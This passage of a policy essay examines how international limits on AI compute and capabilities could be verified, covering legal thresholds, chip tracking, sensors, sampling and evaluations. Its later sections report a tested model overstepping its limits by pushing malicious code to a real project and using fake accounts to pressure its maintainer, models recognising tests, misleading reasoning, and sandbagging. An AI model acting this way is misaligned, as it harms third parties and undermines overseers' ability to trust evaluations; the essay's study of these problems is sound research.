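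But nobody has shown that a 1% error is achievable in a real data centre whose operator is trying to deceive the verifier, and the number of chips will not stay at a million. Global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI data cited in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). If a country's capacity grew at that rate and the percentage error stayed the same, the smallest detectable diversion would also double every seven months.

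### The thresholds already in law

The European Union and three American states have put compute thresholds into legislation:

| Law | Training compute above | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | The company must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it |
| California, SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | A transparency report; large companies must also publish a safety framework |
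| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Duties closely aligned with California's |
| Illinois (from January 2027) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Similar duties; from 2028, a safety framework and an annual independent audit for large companies |

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. The company can contest this, and the Commission can also designate models that used less compute. California relies more heavily on its compute threshold. According to the National Law Review, anyone who trains a model above that threshold, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". The most demanding duties apply only if the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

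The state laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the mandatory outside audit as the main way Illinois goes beyond California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice. That standard may not last, because a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (June 2026).

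These thresholds create only domestic duties. A company may legally cross one. It does its own counting and owes documents and incident reports to its own regulators, but no other state gains a right to ask questions or send inspectors. The EU AI Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, which are the ones a rival government would most want to know about. The closest equivalent in arms control is the tonnage above which a state must declare a chemical plant. Exceeding that tonnage is legal, and the declaration only helps inspectors decide where to look.

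Even for that purpose, compute is an imperfect guide to risk. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, noted in October 2025 that California's threshold would miss the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. US government tests had indicated that those models were far easier to hijack, or to talk out of their safety rules, than similar American ones. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings (reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025) that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed which companies to cover among the design decisions facing California.

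### A significant quantity that shrinks

The IAEA's significant quantity is partly a convention, but physics limits how low it can go. A given bomb design requires as much plutonium now as it did in 1977. By contrast, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, and nobody knows where the decline will stop.

The compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has been falling, but estimates of the rate differ widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which this compute halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. It also cites a factor of about 3 a year for open-weight models, which anybody can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6.

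Some recent estimates are much higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached it with successively less compute. A weighted average of the resulting trends is a factor of 60 a year, and the median is about 16.

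Ho explains why the range is so wide. Companies often do not disclose how much compute they used, and models outgrow the standard tests before a long trend can emerge. With only a handful of models at each level, a trend line can produce absurd results, such as a factor of 30,000 a year. The estimates also only partly capture the improvements developers make after initial training. Still, different methods suggest a severalfold fall each year, and even a rate at the low end of the estimates is a serious problem for a treaty.

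The table shows how many of the chips in the earlier example a developer would need, running for 100 days, to match a model that originally took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP:

| Time since the first model | Compute falls 3× a year | 10× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 year | 9,600 | 2,900 | 480 |
| 2 years | 3,200 | 290 | 8 |
| 3 years | 1,100 | 29 | Fewer than one |

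The figure in the bottom right-hand corner deserves little weight because it extends a very uncertain rate over three years. But even the rate in the slowest column is a problem. If the significant quantity for plutonium shrank at that rate, it would drop from 8 kg to 300 grams in three years.

Part of the saving comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of the compute. A verifier that counts only the compute used to train the smaller model misses the compute used to train the larger one. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent, since one state's bomb does not reduce the plutonium that another state needs.

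New York's legislators first tried to close this gap. According to JD Supra, the RAISE Act as first passed covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, instead defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting both the original run and later training. This should catch a developer who splits one large run into several stages, but a distilled copy of a large model can fall below the threshold.

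The total also leaves out the computing a model does after training, when it answers requests. So-called reasoning models give better answers if they can work on a problem for longer, so an owner could get more out of a model trained just below the threshold by using more computing on each answer. Barnett notes that if dangerous results took a great deal of this computing, only large clusters could supply it, and the verifier might already be monitoring those. Ordinary use is harder to control because a few chips are enough to run a leading model, though training it may take 10,000 or 100,000.

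*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that better methods help large training runs much more than small ones. As Ho summarises the results, switching from an older design to the transformer, on which today's language models are built, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A small hidden cluster might therefore gain less from better methods than a large declared one, which would make the verifier's task somewhat easier.

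However, the "small" scales in these experiments are very small. One of the chips in the earlier example performs 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP in 25 seconds. A hidden cluster of 1,000 such chips could perform 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 100 days, which is far above the range the researchers tested and well within the range where they expect large savings.

### Moving the threshold

Supporters of compute limits accept that a fixed threshold will go out of date, but argue that verification needs to cover only the most advanced models for a limited time, and that regulators can revise the threshold as they learn more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving regulators the power to revise it quickly, using capability tests to recalibrate it when a model matches the previous best performance with less compute.

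Verifiers have good reason to concentrate on the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. If that continues, the first model with a new capability will probably come from a very large cluster, and a verifier that watches only such clusters has a good chance of getting advance warning. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to the use of thousands of chips for several months, which also spares universities and small companies from monitoring.

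But the reply combines two aims that a single compute threshold cannot serve for long, because they require opposite adjustments. Governments that want early notice of the newest models should raise the threshold over time, because a fixed one will cover more and more ordinary models as training runs grow. To keep a particular capability out of reach, such as help with making a biological weapon, they should lower it, because developers will need less and less compute to produce that capability.

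For the second aim, verification gives governments time. Suppose a verifier can find any cluster of more than 1,000 chips, and that a hidden run can last 100 days. A hidden cluster could produce a capability that originally took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP once the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 29. That would take about three years if the compute needed fell threefold each year, a year and a half if it fell tenfold, and ten months if it fell sixtyfold. Three years would be valuable if governments used them to prepare defences, but ten months might be less time than they needed to negotiate the treaty.

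Lowering the threshold extends this period but makes the accounting harder. In the country with a million chips, one run a year at the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold could be hidden if 0.8% of chip time were unexplained. With a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 0.08% would be enough. Inspectors would also have to include many smaller data centres. Barnett expects this kind of control to become infeasible at some point, for example if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

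Governments might also slow the decline itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that restricting compute may slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers need compute to develop and test more efficient methods. Barnett considers direct restrictions on some AI research necessary if governments want to hold back progress for more than a few months. To verify those restrictions, inspectors would need to know what scientists were working on, including in classified programmes, which is much the same difficulty they face with biological weapons.

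A revisable threshold also needs an institution that revises it on time, and the precedents are poor. The IAEA has used 8 kg for plutonium since the 1970s, and the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took two years to list the Novichok agents. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, a two-year delay would leave the threshold a hundred times too high. In California, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers SB 53 covers, according to a state Assembly committee analysis. The state's Department of Technology will instead send legislators recommendations every year from 2027, but any change will need a new law, which adds delay.

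A treaty could lower the threshold by a fixed factor each year unless a large majority of the parties voted against it, much as a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless a large majority of the Executive Council votes to stop it. The parties would still have to agree on the factor. If they chose 3 and the correct factor was 10, the threshold would be about 37 times too high after three years. The opposite error would make it 37 times too low, and inspectors would have to search many more places for smaller clusters than necessary. Capability tests could help to correct the factor, but only for models that the testers could examine, and a developer who had found a much more efficient method would have a strong incentive to keep it secret.

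## How could declarations about AI be checked?

Governments that set a compute threshold still need to know whether developers are telling the truth about what they run. Suppose a treaty required every country to declare its large AI clusters (groups of connected chips that can work on one job) and to report what it did with them. Each of the four tasks that Baker and colleagues set for a verifier would then address one way to cheat. An operator could lie about a job, describe a forbidden job honestly and hope nobody notices, run a secret job on a declared cluster, or build a cluster and never declare it.

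Inspectors can expose a path to a nuclear bomb by detecting any one of its steps, but a cheating AI developer needs only one of these four routes and will choose the one where it is least likely to be caught. If a verifier would catch the first three kinds of cheating 95% of the time but find a hidden cluster only 20% of the time, its chance of catching a careful cheater is about 20%, and raising the 95% to 99% would not help. Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime is about as strong as its weakest part. A cheater might also combine smaller violations, for example by taking half the chips it needs from a declared cluster and half from a hidden one. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest looking for violations half as large in each place.

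Extra verification methods help if they address the same weak point. Two independent methods that each have a 50% chance of finding a hidden cluster together have a 75% chance. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

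### Security features inside the chip

Of the verification layers, security features built into chips give the most direct evidence of what a chip computes. Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which result. Recent Nvidia chips also offer confidential computing, which runs an agreed program on data from several parties without showing any of them the others' data. With both features, a verifier could test a secret model without seeing it.

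But the verifier would have to trust a chip that the other side owns, keeps in its own building and may have designed. Security features on chips have a poor record. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student used a laptop to break an Intel security module with a high security certification in 2020, and that 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD security features came to light in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

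Confidential computing on the H100 generation also could not cover a frontier training run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it did not yet support jobs that use several chips together, although Nvidia had suggested that the next generation would.

### Taps on the cables

A network tap copies the data that passes along a cable. Individual AI chips exchange about a terabyte a second over proprietary connections, so tapping those would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Connections between servers are slower and easier to tap, but at 100 gigabytes a second they would still fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so taps would have to keep only random samples.

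Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose tapping only the links between the data centre and the outside world in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). This would not stop a forbidden training run, but the operator would have to send the trained model out through those links to use it elsewhere, or send its answers out through them if the model stayed in the building. The design depends on guards and cameras to ensure there is no other way out. The device exists only as a specification, and the researchers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

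### One check from start to finish

Suppose a company declares that it uses a data centre only to answer customers' requests with an approved model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a proposed system, describes how a verifier could check this without reading the requests or seeing the model:

1. The taps compute a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anybody alters the data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the data. The verifier receives the hashes and the company keeps the data.
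2. Some time later, the verifier picks a few of the hashes at random.
3. The company brings the matching data and the model into a sealed facility with no outside connections. Computers there calculate the hashes again, which would expose any change to the records.
4. The computers give the approved model the same requests and compare its answers with the recorded ones.
5. Only a result in an agreed form, such as pass or fail, leaves the facility.

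An AI company has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will check, as nuclear fuel factories do when they file their figures in a secure mailbox each day.

Both sides also have to trust the facility. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and guards the computers so that it can rely on the result, and the company's side controls everything that leaves so that its secrets stay inside. The working draft also proposes repeating each calculation on several different machines and comparing the results. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers this kind of check a great improvement on human inspection, because inspectors remember what they see, whereas both sides can examine the code in advance to make sure it retains nothing. If such a check worked, it would ease the trade-off between transparency and security that has made arms control difficult.

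Random sampling can detect false records with relatively few checks. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of exposing the misreporting, however many records there are. In the country with a million chips, a hidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP took about 0.8% of a year's chip time. If the operator disguised it as ordinary work in 0.8% of its records, about 370 checks would have a 95% chance of finding a false one. Lowering the threshold tenfold would raise that to about 3,700 checks, still a manageable number. But a sample can include only work that left a record, so the taps must capture all of it.

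The re-run also has to distinguish a false record from an honest one. A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words) and usually picks each one partly at random. Even with the same random numbers, small differences in how chips do the arithmetic can change the answer, so even an honest record may not match the re-run exactly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes re-running the model with the recorded random seed and counting the tokens that differ. *DiFR* (2025) presents methods designed to tolerate the small differences. A wrong setting affects the output consistently, so fairly small samples are enough to catch it. Generating a million tokens costs only a few dollars, so if each of the 370 checks covered 10,000 tokens, the computing might cost $10 to $20 in total. Nearly all the expense would be in building and guarding the facility.

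The number of mismatches the verifier tolerates also matters because an operator could use them to carry hidden information. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each mismatch could carry at most 17 bits. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so smuggling it out this way would take at least 470 billion mismatched tokens. If the verifier accepted mismatches in 1% of tokens, the operator would have to send out at least 47 trillion tokens. A strict limit can therefore make the theft very slow without requiring every token to match.

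Training is harder to check than answers. Developers save copies of a model during training, and the verifier could re-run the training between two copies. However, a dishonest developer might produce a record that passes this check but does not describe how it really made the model. Baker and colleagues review defences such as requiring random starting weights and a random order for the training data, but these have had only limited testing. A random order also does not suit training in which the model generates new data as it learns.

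Cryptography may eventually make the sealed facility unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) prefers such proofs because anyone can check them without trusting the hardware, but treats the computation they require as the main problem. Re-running a sample takes much less computation but gives only statistical confidence. The working draft proposes switching to cryptographic proofs if they become practical.

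### Sensors on the power supply

Electricity meters can't reliably measure how much computing a chip has done, because the same chip can run at anything from under 1% to about 90% of its peak speed, and its power draw does not rise in proportion to the number of operations. Several researchers have instead looked for patterns in the electrical current that distinguish training from other work.

In two studies from 2026, researchers trained classifiers on labelled examples. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97% accuracy with measurements of the current, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% with readings from the chips. But some disguises absent from the training examples cut detection to 48% in the first study and 43% in the second. Gargiulo and Kulp brought detection back up to at least 98% with another test.

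*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the source of those figures, tests a method intended to work without examples of cheating. Kimpson clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of work. A program learned what the current looked like when the chip was reading requests, writing answers or idle, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second intervals that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a day-long test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds.

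The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips and a sensor on each would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off many sensors at once, but Kimpson tested only one chip. That chip was also idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours and spent less than half an hour writing answers, so the false alarm rate on a busy chip could be as high as six an hour.

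The method also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. If an operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is making them, the program may learn to treat training as normal. It will then raise no alarm when hidden training takes place, and the verifier may wrongly conclude that the operator is complying. Kimpson recommends supervising the recordings, spreading them over several sessions and then running known training to see whether the alarm goes off. Inspectors who compare nuclear warheads with a reference warhead have the same problem, because they must first establish that the reference is genuine.

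A correct alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The method worked very well on one network of 168 million parameters running on a single chip. But a frontier data centre runs far larger models on thousands of chips, and the verifier would have to record every one of its many more kinds of permitted work.

### People who know

Large AI projects have involved hundreds of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who build and maintain data centres. Any of them might report a violation or reveal one by accident.

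A government can monitor its citizens' calls and computers, so a whistleblower programme needs more than a telephone number. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier keep a secure office nearby, and that the treaty require staff to visit it regularly so that a whistleblower would not stand out. At the office, employees could compare the company's declarations with what they know. Even an employee who is unaware of any violation may notice that a declared job never ran on the machines they maintain. Interviews would work similarly, but they rely on inconsistencies in the answers of people who may be trying to hide something.

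The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 300 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 95%. With 20 people, it is 18%. A government could keep the group small, choose people it trusts and watch them closely. AI systems that write code and run experiments may reduce the number of people it needs. People would still have to build and supply a new data centre, so a secret construction project may be easier to expose through such reports than secret work in an existing building.

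National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's consent, and exiles and spies first exposed several of Iran's nuclear sites. But intelligence tips about AI would draw the same accusations of bias as they do in nuclear safeguards. The personnel-based methods could start sooner than the technical ones because they need little new technology, but nobody can say with much confidence how often they would catch a state determined to cheat.

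### Finding hidden data centres

Operators can hide clusters from taps and sensors by not declaring them. To find such clusters, a verifier would look for chips missing from the records, unexplained demand for electricity, buildings with unusual cooling equipment, and people who worked on the site.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a survey by Epoch AI to show how much outsiders can already see. Of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Verifiers would also need to know where the chips are, but Epoch's catalogue of data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covered only 15% of them. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a thorough search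 would find more.

Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed assumed in the earlier calculations, 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold in American state laws, in about 290 days. A building near the limit of satellite detection could therefore hold enough chips for such a run. As the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls, smaller sites become important, which look more like ordinary buildings and employ fewer people.

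Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the monitoring of declared ones does. They also compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that these focused more on controlling known facilities than on finding hidden ones. If a regime is only as strong as its weakest part, much of this effort is misdirected, because better monitoring of declared clusters does nothing about undeclared ones.

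Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips to searching for buildings. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centres and at the factories, then use cameras to make sure that none left unnoticed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this agreement would also gather the chips into monitored facilities. If governments could track every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. At the present rate of growth, the chips that exist today would make up about 3% of the world's computing capacity after three years. They would still pose a risk, because developers would need fewer of them for the same result.

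### What chip smuggling shows

The United States was restricting exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. Smugglers still get some chips past such controls, because after a legal first sale a dealer can resell a chip or someone can divert it in transit.

A treaty would have to detect when even a small share of chips goes missing. If a register covered 99.9% of the world's 20.2 million chips, about 20,000 would be unregistered. If those were as fast as the chips in the earlier calculations and ended up with one developer, they could complete a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run in about 144 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore think any system based on physical inspections must prevent smuggling.

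Treaty inspectors could ask a chip's registered owner to show them the chip, a great advantage over customs officers. If 20,000 of the 20.2 million registered chips had disappeared, inspectors who asked to see about 3,000 chips, chosen at random worldwide, would have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip.

The owner of a missing chip might say that it failed and was scrapped, much as nuclear operators say that missing plutonium is in the waste. Baker and colleagues would therefore have the verifier track sampled chips from the factory to their destruction. Random checks also cannot find chips that were never registered, including those smuggled before the treaty began. To find these, the verifier would need old sales records, informants and intelligence agencies.

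### What exists in late 2026

The most practical demonstration so far was in model testing. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI developer Anthropic showed that organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on each one's private data without revealing that data to the others. Harack believes companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today. But the three organisations were cooperating, so the demonstration did not show whether the system would withstand a participant determined to break it.

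Engineers are also building larger tests. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo reports that it is preparing a pilot combining network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. Amodo has an obvious interest in the field and gives no results yet. It also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on racks of H100 servers. That team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including the failures.

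| Method | Stage in late 2026 | Known performance |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential testing of a model | Demonstration among cooperating organisations | No evidence against a hostile state |
| Re-running a sample of answers | Usable for spot checks if the verifier has the model; pilot under construction | Small samples are enough; computing cost is negligible |
| Current sensors | Laboratory test on one chip | 188 of 188 hidden episodes found; one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
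| Hashing all traffic in and out | Design only | None |
| Sealed facility that rival states both trust | Proposal | None |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Common in other fields | Unknown for secret state projects |

### Could it work against a determined state?

Optimists can point out that every part of the system has at least a plausible design. Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and outlined an answer to every problem they identified in the six layers. Harack expects a complete system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater physical access can often substitute for the technology, so governments could begin before it is ready.

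The best argument for combining several imperfect methods is that a state cheating in secret has to escape detection every time, while the verifier needs to catch it only once. None of the methods has to be unbreakable, as long as together they make the risk of exposure outweigh the benefit of cheating.

The doubts come largely from the same people. Harack warns that confidential computing was not designed to withstand a great power, and that relying on it might be foolhardy if the United States or China tried hard to break it. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. The working draft notes that a state could build a copy of the verification system, practise attacks on it in secret, and use only those that proved reliable, which would weaken the argument about repeated risk. The system's designers hope that enough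 independent defences would make this impractical, but nobody has shown that they would.

The sceptics have the stronger case for now. Having a plausible answer to every known problem justifies funding the research, but a government deciding whether to limit its own AI programme needs to know how well the system works against people trying to defeat it. Kimpson's test, for example, used disguises that did not adapt to the detector. Publishing the failures that a hostile testing team finds would be more informative than publishing another design.

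Both sides would also have to accept the tests. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers that the Safe AI Forum published in November, distinguishes three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. As the names suggest, a state might offer access to people and places, evidence about particular computations, or equipment that does the checking. A government that refused one of these might accept another. The paper also discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both would trust, but it does not claim that the methods are ready. They vary in maturity, and finding arrangements that both governments could accept will take more research, testing and consultation with officials and companies.

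The biggest problem for the optimists may be how long the research would take. Five years would be fast by the standards of arms control, but if the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a training run that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 120 by then. A verification system introduced then might still be able to monitor the largest and most advanced projects, but it would probably be too late to keep today's capabilities out of reach. Governments that wanted to restrict those capabilities would have to start with inspectors, cameras, interviews and their own intelligence services, and improve the technical checks while the agreement was in force.

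## Can an AI system's capabilities be verified?

A sealed facility could run an agreed test on a rival's model and release only a pass or a fail, but both governments would still have to decide what that result meant. A rule that no model may be able to help a novice make a biological weapon is harder to verify than a limit on chips, which inspectors can count, because the rule covers how a model would respond to every possible request. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify, because techniques for examining the models' inner workings are inadequate. Testers therefore mostly give a model tasks and see what it does.

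An AI model's capabilities are much harder to measure than uranium enrichment. Two competent teams can test the same model and honestly report very different results, whereas competent laboratories that analyse the same uranium sample should find the same share of uranium-235, within an error that each can state in advance.

### What a failed test leaves open

If a model completes a task, testers can normally assume it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the request badly, left out a tool it needed or stopped too early. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what a more skilled or more patient user could get from the same model.

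The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. A tester who tries ten times has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one success, while a criminal who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has found the same problem in its own work. *Updates on AISI's work* summarises a 2026 study of the limits testers usually put on how much computing a model can use. Raising these limits changed how capable the models appeared, how difficult the tasks they could solve were, and how fast the leading models seemed to be improving. In another 2026 study, the institute tested seven models on simulated attacks against two computer networks. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of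 levelling off. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have unknowingly published a figure that was much too low.

A nuclear accountant can set an alarm level from the standard error of the measurements. Nobody has a comparable figure for the elicitation gap, because calculating it would require knowing the best performance anyone could get from the model. The error is also mostly in one direction, because a poor test usually makes a model look weaker than it is.

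A model can pass a test without having the skill the test was meant to measure. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers can often catch cheating by reading the record of the model's actions, but then the result depends on their judgement as well as the score. A valid score still might not show what governments care about. Baker and colleagues point out that even if a verifier proved that a model scored below the limit on a risk test, somebody would still have to show that staying below the limit made the world safer.

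### The July 2026 incident

Testers can narrow the elicitation gap by making test conditions more realistic and switching off a model's safeguards, but this can be dangerous. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tested models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems.

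Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the models under test, was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its written reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as personas in the exercise. UK AISI found that no harm resulted. It no longer provides internet access by default in its cyber tests, which makes them safer but may make them less realistic.

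In the institute's full account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether other models would do the same. They wrote 100 simulated security challenges, each with a permitted target, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read each model's reasoning to see why it held back when it did.

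| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
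| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

These figures measure propensity (what a model tends to do) rather than capability (what it can do), but a low figure is open to the same doubts. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it saw practical barriers, so its score is weak evidence of what it would do if the attack were easier. Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for its working record, and its rate might have been higher in longer tests.

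### Models that recognise a test

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, both released after Mythos 5, behaved far better, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct 45% of the time, much less often than the newer Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say with confidence whether the newer models had better values or were better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree on which explanation is right.

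As a rough calculation, suppose that Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it recognises a test. If it otherwise attacked 60% of the time, as Mythos 5 did, it would have to recognise 99.5% of the tests to end up with an attack rate of 0.3%. If it otherwise attacked 10% of the time, it would have to recognise 97%. Test recognition therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement, although a model may also recognise a test without writing that down. Some of the improvement is probably real, but a verifier could not tell how much.

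A model that believes its surroundings are fake may also do things it would not do to real people, so a test could overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the others, so the researchers left Astra out of their replays of the original incident. They still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 had wrongly believed that a real person was simulated.

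Other tests have the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The share was highest in scenarios such as resisting shutdown, where a verifier would most want to see normal behaviour. UK AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment, and the agent still worked out the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of the research.

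Asking the model doesn't solve the problem either. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its full record with a summary so that it can keep working. Järviniemi and colleagues took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on in a simulation or asked it about the situation. With more evidence, the model more often answered that an attack would harm a real person. But when it carried on, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that doing so would cause harm.

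An interview with the model is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when given a task. Its written reasoning is more useful, and made the investigation possible, but it can also mislead. Mythos 5 regularly gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's instruction file for AI coding assistants, even though many human programmers use such files. A monitor that accepted these reasons would not have flagged a problem.

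### Underperforming on purpose

A model that recognises a capability test might also deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. In a December 2024 demonstration, the British evaluator Apollo Research gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiplication problems and a document stating that developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored above 50%. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 34%.

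That experiment was designed to produce the behaviour, so it does not show how often models sandbag unprompted. For verification between states, the model's owner is at least as great a concern as the model itself. A government could hide an ability by training a model to perform badly unless the request contained a secret phrase, whereas it could not make a uranium sample appear less enriched only while an inspector was measuring it.

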